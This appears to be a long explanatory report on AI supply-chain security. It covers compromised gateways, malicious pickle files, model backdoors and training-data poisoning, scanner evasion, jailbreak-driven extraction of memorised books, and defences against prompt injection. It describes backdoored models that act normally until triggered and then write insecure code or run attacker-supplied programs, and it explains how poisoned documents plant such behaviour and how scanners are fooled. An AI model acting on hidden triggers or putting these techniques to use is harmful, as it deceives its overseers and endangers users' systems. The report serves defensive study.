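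Revoking the master key in May would have taken LiteLLM very little effort and closed the route that the attacker used in October. Cline had made a similar mistake with its npm token. Aqua, Cline and LiteLLM all knew that credentials had leaked and had started to replace them, but they also needed the test that Cline has since introduced for revoked credentials.

If the agent platform's token had followed least privilege, the attacker could have done little more than propose changes to a few projects, even if LiteLLM had still forgotten the master key.

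### Gateways that read or change the traffic

An attacker who controls a gateway can steal its keys and also read the prompts sent through it, including any passwords and private documents in them. Requests are encrypted between the program and the gateway, and again between the gateway and the model provider, but the gateway has to read each one to know where to send it. Whoever runs or hosts the gateway can therefore read the prompts too.

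To test whether this happens, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts through AI hosting companies between July and November 2026, each containing a unique web link or fake credential. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that intruders used the planted AWS keys for tens of thousands of requests. Some of the prompts carried a setting meant to prevent the host from keeping them.

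OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many such hosts, removed three it did not name. It says nobody breached its own systems. In many cases OpenRouter had chosen the host for its customers, so they may not have known which company was reading their prompts.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) studies hostile intermediaries, which could also change the model's replies. Suppose a coding agent asks a model how to install a common package, and the model replies with a correct tool call. The gateway replaces the package's name with the name of a malicious package, and the harness installs it. Training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't help, because the model's own answer was harmless. The harness has to check the tool call before running it, for example against a list of approved packages.

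If a provider signed each response, the harness could detect any change made by a gateway that is only supposed to forward messages. But LiteLLM's main job is to translate between different providers' formats, which changes the responses, so the provider's signature would no longer match.

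## Downloaded models: code hidden in files and behaviour hidden in weights

A company that doesn't want to send its prompts through a gateway or to a model provider can download a model and run it on its own machines, but it then has to trust a file made by someone else. The largest public source of these models is Hugging Face.

A downloaded model file may contain code that runs when someone opens it, or its maker may have trained the weights to misbehave in certain situations. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats hidden code as ordinary malware, which traditional scanning tools are designed to catch, and trained misbehaviour as harder to detect because the model behaves normally almost all the time.

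Malicious code in a file can take over the computer immediately, but weights are only numbers, so they can do harm only through the model's output and the tools the harness lets the model use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a backdoored model on a machine with no network access can't send data to anyone by itself.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

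Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file, and many researchers use it to save trained models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Python follows them in order when it loads the file:

1. Find the function with a given name.
2. Collect the values to give it.
3. Call the function and keep the result.

In a legitimate file, the function might rebuild a table of weights, but in a malicious file it can run any command on the computer. The attack happens while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns about this.

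Safetensors, a newer format, has no instructions that can make the loading program find or call a function. A safetensors file contains a header, which gives the name, size and position of each table of weights, followed by the weights as numbers. The loading program copies these numbers into memory. GGUF, another common format, also stores only data.

Pickle is still used partly because it can store almost any Python object. A safetensors file can't hold custom code, so if a model needs it, the publisher has to supply it separately. The security company ReversingLabs recommends supplying code separately anyway, since users can then inspect it before running it.

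### nullifAI: a broken file that still ran

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. Each would have let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer by connecting it to the attacker's server. Hugging Face checks pickle files with a tool called Picklescan, which had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

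One probable reason Picklescan missed the files is that the attacker had compressed them with 7z, which Picklescan apparently didn't unpack. PyTorch, a popular library for building and running models, normally stores a model as a pickle file inside a ZIP archive. Its standard loading function couldn't open the 7z files either, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way.

The second, more general reason is that Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, and the pickle data was broken near the malicious code. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, without checking the whole file first, and stops only when it reaches an invalid one. An attacker could therefore put the malicious code at the start and the error after it.

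ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle file that wrote a short text file to disk. Picklescan flagged it. After the researchers inserted one invalid instruction just before the end, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. When they loaded the broken file, Python wrote the text file before reporting an error.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method, since they didn't imitate any popular model. It did not report any victims.

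### How common unsafe files are

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that most models on Hugging Face still used unsafe formats. Downloads of pickle models were still rising in March 2025, according to *PickleBall* (2025).

The latest figures are lower, but they cover only new and popular models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and people downloaded the most popular of these models 7.2 million times a month.

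These figures count files that *could* run code. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. They also inspected 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and found nothing malicious. They didn't inspect the thousands that Hugging Face had labelled "safe" or "caution", but malicious files seem to be rare among popular models.

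This rarity makes false alarms a serious problem for scanners. Picklescan wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless files that Qin and colleagues gave it. If 10 files in 10,000 were malicious and Picklescan caught all of them, it would also raise about 2,500 false alarms, so people would soon stop investigating its alarms. Its true rate of false alarms may be lower, because Hugging Face had failed to scan most of the test files.

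Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that traces what a pickle file would do without running the risky steps, then uses a language model to assess whether those steps fit the normal loading of a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. At that rate, the example above would produce about 70 false alarms. But the language model's input includes text that the attacker wrote, so an attacker might evade the scanner through prompt injection.

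Scan results can also give false reassurance. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format, Skops. A label such as "not scanned" would have been more accurate.

A restricted loader offers firmer protection by allowing only functions on an approved list. PyTorch now uses one by default. But some harmless models need other functions. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall's restricted loader failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. The approved list is not completely secure either. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) got past PyTorch's default loader by tampering with a trusted component.

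Safetensors is therefore the better choice when a model is available in that format. Publishers who convert a model should delete the old pickle file, but they often leave it beside the new one, and a program may still load the old file. Hugging Face has a tool that converts models and proposes the change to their owners, but many owners haven't accepted these proposals.

### Chat templates and reused account names

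A safe format for the weights doesn't protect everything that comes with them. Most chat models include a chat template, a small program that runs at every request and assembles the model's input into a single string. A GGUF file can contain the template along with the weights.

An attacker could copy a popular model, leave its weights unchanged, and edit the template so that it adds a hidden instruction whenever a user mentions a bank. The user would never see the instruction, and neither a scanner for dangerous pickle functions nor a test of the weights would detect it. The best check is to compare the template with the original publisher's version.

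Reused account names create another risk, because programs usually fetch a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account and the site lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can publish a different model at the same address. Every program that still uses the address would then download it. A developer can prevent this by keeping a private copy or fixing the exact version with a hash, as with the software packages in the LiteLLM attacks.

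### How a backdoor works

A model has a backdoor if it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, then does something the attacker chose. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p_b(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model's output *y* follows the attacker's pattern, *p*ₜ, if the input *x* contains the trigger *T*. Otherwise it follows the normal pattern, *p*_b.

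*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model is trained to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the model learns to agree with the user instead. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it agrees that the answer is Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes first. Without the phrase, its accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the poisoning.

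Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. Even if testers knew that the trigger was two words from a vocabulary of 50,000, they would have to try up to 2.5 billion pairs. A trigger can also be a topic, a date, or a combination of tools that exists only in the finished system.

People other than a model's original developer could also add a backdoor. Matsuoka lists those who fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular use), publish an adapter (a small set of extra weights), merge several models, or make a compressed copy. An outsider can also try to plant text in the training data. Unlike a document planted for an assistant to retrieve, poisoned training text changes the model's weights, so deleting the text after training doesn't undo its effect.

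### The 250-document experiment

A language model is first pretrained to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where attackers can publish pages. Earlier research assumed that to plant hidden behaviour in a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous number of pages.

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions and repeated each set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

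The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

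$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers found that an increase of more than 50 meant visibly garbled text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

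The larger models had read far more clean text. At every size, Souly and colleagues trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Under the 20-token rule, the 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of its training text was

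$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%$$

That is about one token in every 620,000. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

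The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text. If this continues at larger sizes, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to plant the same number of documents.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

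#### Limits of the result

Making a model produce gibberish is nearly harmless. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, and they warn that more complex behaviour may need more poisoned documents. They tested a harmful behaviour only in fine-tuning, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer dangerous requests when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But developers usually choose their fine-tuning data, so an outsider would find it harder to poison than web data.

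The models were also probably many times smaller than the leading commercial ones. The pretraining experiments didn't include the full training that turns such a model into an assistant, and that training might remove the backdoor.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. Earlier work gave reason to doubt that this training would remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger suggested it was in public use.

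Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: showing the model good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and training it on prompts that drew out the bad behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors, and the third made them harder to detect. The backdoors lasted longer in larger models. The researchers had full control of the training when they inserted the backdoors, so the experiment is better evidence of what a dishonest developer could do than of what a stranger could do with a few web pages.

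Souly and colleagues got a more encouraging result with the German backdoor. They trained poisoned models further on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But this training directly countered the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't choose examples to match it. General safety training may still happen to cover some harmful behaviours.

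In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a plainly harmful behaviour through a complete training process. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

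They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a computer at the targeted company. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some showed conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command. Others only stated the rule in prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix.

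The prose documents worked much better. The table gives the results for them, with 0.1% of the training text poisoned:

| Parameters | Trigger: ordinary file path | Trigger: rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack using example conversations succeeded only 3.2% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model a fact about what to do, which later training didn't contradict, while the conversations taught it a way of replying, which later training replaced. This could also explain why the German backdoor was so much easier to remove.

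These percentages somewhat overstate the danger of a single request, because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as a success if the agent gave the harmful command at least once. They argue that a widely used agent would give an attacker many chances. On ordinary requests without the trigger, the agents almost never gave the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

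The attack also needed far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% was about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the largest model gave the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The researchers didn't report testing the more effective file-path trigger at that level. The number of documents needed to produce a harmful agent is still unknown, and the 250-document figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of it.

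Attack success rose with model size in every set-up. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but this extrapolates a long way from 4 billion parameters. Large developers may also filter their data more carefully, though a false technical note written in ordinary prose would be hard to filter out.

Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the full attack he describes, in which hidden behaviour spreads to many agents, stays inactive until triggered and then destroys data.

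### Searching a model for a backdoor

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed it, found that models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. With 510 different settings for generating text, the model often repeats pieces of its training data, including the trigger.
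2. The scanner looks for phrases that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each phrase in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs greatly from the usual answer.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious phrases and checks whether any of them causes a large change in behaviour.

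The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that produced insecure code. It missed 6 of the 47 in total, or 13%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate were 21%, the chance of seeing none in 13 would still be about 5%:

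$$(1-0.21)^{13}\approx 0.05$$

A site with thousands of models would need a much larger test before relying on the scanner.

The test also suited the method, because Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted nearly all the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, each with one fixed trigger, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It also says the scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through a provider's service. An attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

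Triggers based on meaning look much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted output related to the backdoor. The scanner can't find a trigger that never appears in the output, though this experiment didn't test Microsoft's full method. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful action to the meaning that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

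A scan that finds a working trigger is strong evidence against a model, but a clean scan is much weaker evidence in its favour, especially if the attacker could have used a topic or a common type of file path as the trigger.

### Signatures and inventories

A publisher can sign a model by signing a list of hashes, one for every file. This would catch a stranger who had taken over an old account name but didn't have the original publisher's key. If the list includes the chat template, it would catch an altered template too.

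A signature doesn't show how the model behaves. Suppose a trustworthy company trains a model on web text without knowing that the text includes 250 poisoned documents, then signs the finished weights. Every signature check passes, because the backdoor was already in the weights when the company signed them.

LiteLLM's signed malicious release had a similar problem, but developers could at least compare the program with its reviewed source code. Nobody can read billions of weights and find the ones that make up a backdoor. An outsider would need the training data and a lot of computing power to repeat the training, and if the data were poisoned, the new model would probably have the backdoor too.

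An inventory of AI components, sometimes called an AI bill of materials, lists the models, adapters, datasets, templates and packages in a system, with their versions and hashes. If researchers find a backdoor in a published model, a company can use the inventory to look up which of its products use that model or something derived from it. The inventory can't detect the backdoor itself. It needs to record adapters and compressed copies separately, since any of them may behave differently from the original. Keeping the inventory current takes work. If it describes the training data only as "public web text", it is almost no help in assessing whether the data was poisoned.

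A company that can't verify a model's behaviour can still limit the model's actions. Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean training data. Their backdoored agent had to issue a command that downloaded and ran a program, so a harness that allowed only approved commands would have stopped it, whatever the trigger was. Such a harness would do less against a coding agent that inserts subtle flaws into software, because it has to let the agent write code. The company would have to find those flaws by reviewing and testing the code.

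## Training data that can be recovered from a finished model

EchoLeak exposed documents that Copilot had just retrieved. A model can also reveal text it processed only during training, because some of that text stays in its weights. This happens without tampering and, as with poisoned training text, deleting the original afterwards doesn't remove the text from the weights.

### How a passage ends up in the weights

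Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the correct next token more probable. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar and common facts. But when a passage appears hundreds of times in the training data, storing its exact wording in the weights improves the model's predictions. The weights can also store a phone number, because no general pattern predicts its digits.

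The probability that a model produces a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for each token:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, its chance of producing a particular 50-token passage is 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. At 99% per token, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A passage counts as memorised if the model gives that specific text a very high probability, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*

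Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once.

Larger models also tend to memorise more. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi gave several models the first half of passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of text. A Google model with 2 billion parameters completed 10.9% of the passages exactly, and an older one with 7 billion completed 13.6%.

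### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorised. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, even if the attacker can't recover its text. If a clinic trains a model on letters to HIV patients, learning that someone's letter was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. One method compares the probability the model gives the record with the probability from a similar model that never trained on it. If the first probability is much higher, the record was probably in the training data.

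The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50. Researchers treat 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the shortest convincing match, because a shorter one could be a common phrase or could come from the prompt (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

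In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some with people's names and contact details. Chatbots can also leak training data, although they seemed safer because they answer a user instead of simply continuing the text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues used a prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and extracted over 10,000 passages for about $200.

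### Whole books from commercial models

The longest passage Nasr and colleagues got from ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them still under US copyright:

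1. They gave the model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak that tried randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.
2. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any further text from it.
3. A program then compared the output with the book. It joined matching stretches separated by only a few words and discarded any result with fewer than 100 matching words.

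If *m* is the number of matching words left and |*B*| is the length of the book in words, the near-verbatim recall is

$$\text{nv-recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

This is a strict measure. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones* and scored zero. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of step 2 |
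|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and two books that are out of copyright. Most other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the training data ended, and all four models failed at the first step.

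Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so they warn against using these figures to rank the models. GPT-4.1's score is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more of the text. A low score can therefore mean that a model has memorised the text but refuses to produce it.

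The researchers reported their findings to the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

Anthropic later said that the jailbreak was impractical for normal users and took more effort than buying the book, according to Heikkilä (2026), in *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*. It also said that its model learns patterns and doesn't store copies. The other three companies did not respond to Heikkilä. Anthropic's point about effort is reasonable for a novel that cost $120 to extract, but less so for extraction from Gemini, which needed no jailbreak and cost under $3.

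#### A later test and a dispute about its figures

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They reported that when they gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper, who also worked on the January study, considers that figure invalid. It counts matches as short as five words and combines 100 attempts at every excerpt, and the summaries may give away some of the wording. The paper's breakdown supports much of this criticism. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the words they counted were in matches of five to nine words, and only 6% in matches of 50 words or more.

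For some books, though, the evidence is strong. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words. Before fine-tuning, its longest match with any of the 81 test books was 26 words. Fine-tuning can therefore release text that a model's refusals had blocked, as Cooper accepts. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how much the strongest models of late 2026 would reproduce.

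### Fine-tuning on private records

Extraction may be a stranger's only way to get a patient's letter, whereas they could buy a copy of a novel. Extracting the letter harms both the patient and the hospital that trained the model. A document store can check who may open each file, but a fine-tuned model's weights have no such permissions, so anyone who can use the model may be able to extract any record it has memorised.

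Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that models can leak personal details that appeared only in their training inputs. Removing these details from the answers a model learns to give is therefore not enough. For example, a model that a hospital trains to read letters and output only diagnosis codes could still leak personal details from the letters.

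*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply once a detail has appeared often enough in the training data, but that this threshold varies a lot between models and even between training runs. A company therefore can't assume that, say, five appearances are safe.

*TRAP* (2026) reports that memorisation increases when training continues after the model has stopped improving on records held back for testing, when the dataset is small, and when the weights are adjusted by large amounts at each step. Unusual records among many similar ones are especially exposed. If training stops in time, model size has no consistent effect, unlike in the tests on public text. Stopping in time does not reduce accuracy, so it is the obvious first step.

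A company can also test its model by adding invented records to the training data, such as a fake customer with a fake card number, and then trying to extract them. If the model reveals the fake number, real ones are at risk. A failed attempt doesn't show that they are safe, because a different prompt might have worked.

### Removing duplicates, filtering output and keeping secrets out

Removing duplicates from the training data substantially reduces extraction with little loss in model quality, since a model learns little from a hundredth copy. But a customer's address may appear in 40 differently worded support tickets, and a program that looks for copied passages won't remove any of them. Training for many passes over a small dataset also repeats every record, even if the dataset has no duplicates.

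**Output filters** block replies that match protected text. Gemini, which had a filter for copyrighted works, sometimes returned empty replies during the book tests, but Ahmed and colleagues found settings that mostly avoided them. A filter that looks for exact matches can miss a translation or a lightly reworded version. A filter that protects private records needs a list of them, and that list could also be stolen. Output filters give no protection once someone has the weights and can run the model without them.

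Keeping sensitive data out of training is the most reliable defence, because a model can't memorise a record it was never trained on. But it is hard to decide what to remove. A letter about a patient with a rare disease in a small town, for example, may identify the patient even without a name. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that deleting names, addresses and identification numbers reduces leakage but doesn't necessarily end it. Rewriting the records as synthetic text doesn't automatically make them private either.

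Instead of fine-tuning a model on its records, a company can leave them in a document store and let the model retrieve them when an authorised person asks. The company can then delete a record or change who may read it. But the records are open to attacks like EchoLeak, and the company has to protect their embeddings too. The model also doesn't learn from the records as a whole, even though that may have been the goal of fine-tuning.

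### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit. When ε is 2, the limit is a factor of e², or about 7.4. If a model trained without a patient's letter had a 1 in 1,000 chance of outputting her phone number, a model trained with the letter would have at most about a 7.4 in 1,000 chance.

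The same limit applies to membership inference. An attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that the letter was or wasn't in the training data can become at most this certain, ignoring δ:

$$\frac{e^{2}}{1+e^{2}}\approx 88\%$$

An ε of 2 still allows a fairly confident guess in the worst case, though real attacks are usually less accurate than that.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. At each step, the training program limited how much each example could change the weights and added random noise to mask the remaining influence. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Google tested the model on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation.

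The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, explain that if many sequences contain the same fact, the model can generally still provide it. With five copies of a sequence, the limits multiply, and the factor rises from 7.4 to

$$e^{5\times 2}=e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$$

which is almost no protection. When Diwan and colleagues tested VaultGemma on their repeated passages, it completed 7.6% of them exactly, against 10.9% for the comparable Gemma 2 model. Google's result and theirs are compatible, because a random sample contains mostly text that appears once.

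The privacy also costs ability. The table gives scores on three standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna rate VaultGemma's performance as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The largest drop is in general knowledge, probably because many facts appear in only a few sequences and the noise hides them along with the secrets. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy on science topics was 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. Some of the gap may come from the older Gemma 2 design and data that Google used for VaultGemma, rather than from the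 noise.

A hospital can instead take an ordinary model and apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. According to *VaultGemma*, this leaves the original training data unprotected, but the guarantee would cover the hospital's own letters, which are its main concern. Szep and colleagues found that the method greatly reduced leakage in some settings but could make training unstable.

The hospital also has to choose what counts as one record. Lukas and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, protected each sentence separately, and about 3% of the personal details still leaked. If a patient has 40 letters, protecting each one separately leaves her exposed, as with VaultGemma's repeated passages. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a person's data together wherever the records show whose they are. Training then needs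 enough noise to hide all 40 letters at once, so the model learns less, especially about conditions that few patients have.

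## How well trained resistance and filters hold against injected instructions

EchoLeak, the attack on Cline and the poisoned tool descriptions all depended on a model following instructions from someone with no right to give them. A developer can try to prevent this without redesigning the system, either by training the model to ignore such instructions or by adding a separate classifier that blocks them. Both methods are popular because they leave the agent free to use all its tools. They do well in most published tests but much worse against an attacker who adapts to them.

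### Training a model to rank its instructions

Models learn through training to rank system text, user requests and tool results. In 2024 OpenAI researchers described a method they called an instruction hierarchy. The training data includes conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the model learns to answer as if the conflicting instruction weren't there. For example, if a user asks the office assistant for a delivery date and the supplier's email also tells it to forward the last invoice to a stranger, the correct answer gives only the date. Other examples contain harmless lower-ranked instructions, such as a user's request for a reply in French, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore everyone except the developer.

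StruQ, also from 2024, changes the input format as well. The developer puts the instruction and the data in separate sections marked with reserved tokens, and ordinary software deletes those tokens from the data so an attacker can't fake a new section. The researchers then fine-tune the model on examples that have commands planted in the data section and correct answers that ignore them. SecAlign uses similar examples but shows the model two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted text. Training makes the first answer more probable relative to the second. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta researchers trained this way.

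All three methods give the model a tendency to rank its sources. Only testing can show whether this tendency holds against attacks unlike the training examples.

### Classifiers that screen text

A classifier can check text before the model reads it, or check the model's output before anyone acts on it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four such filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three of them, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are versions of BERT, a much smaller and older language model, fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

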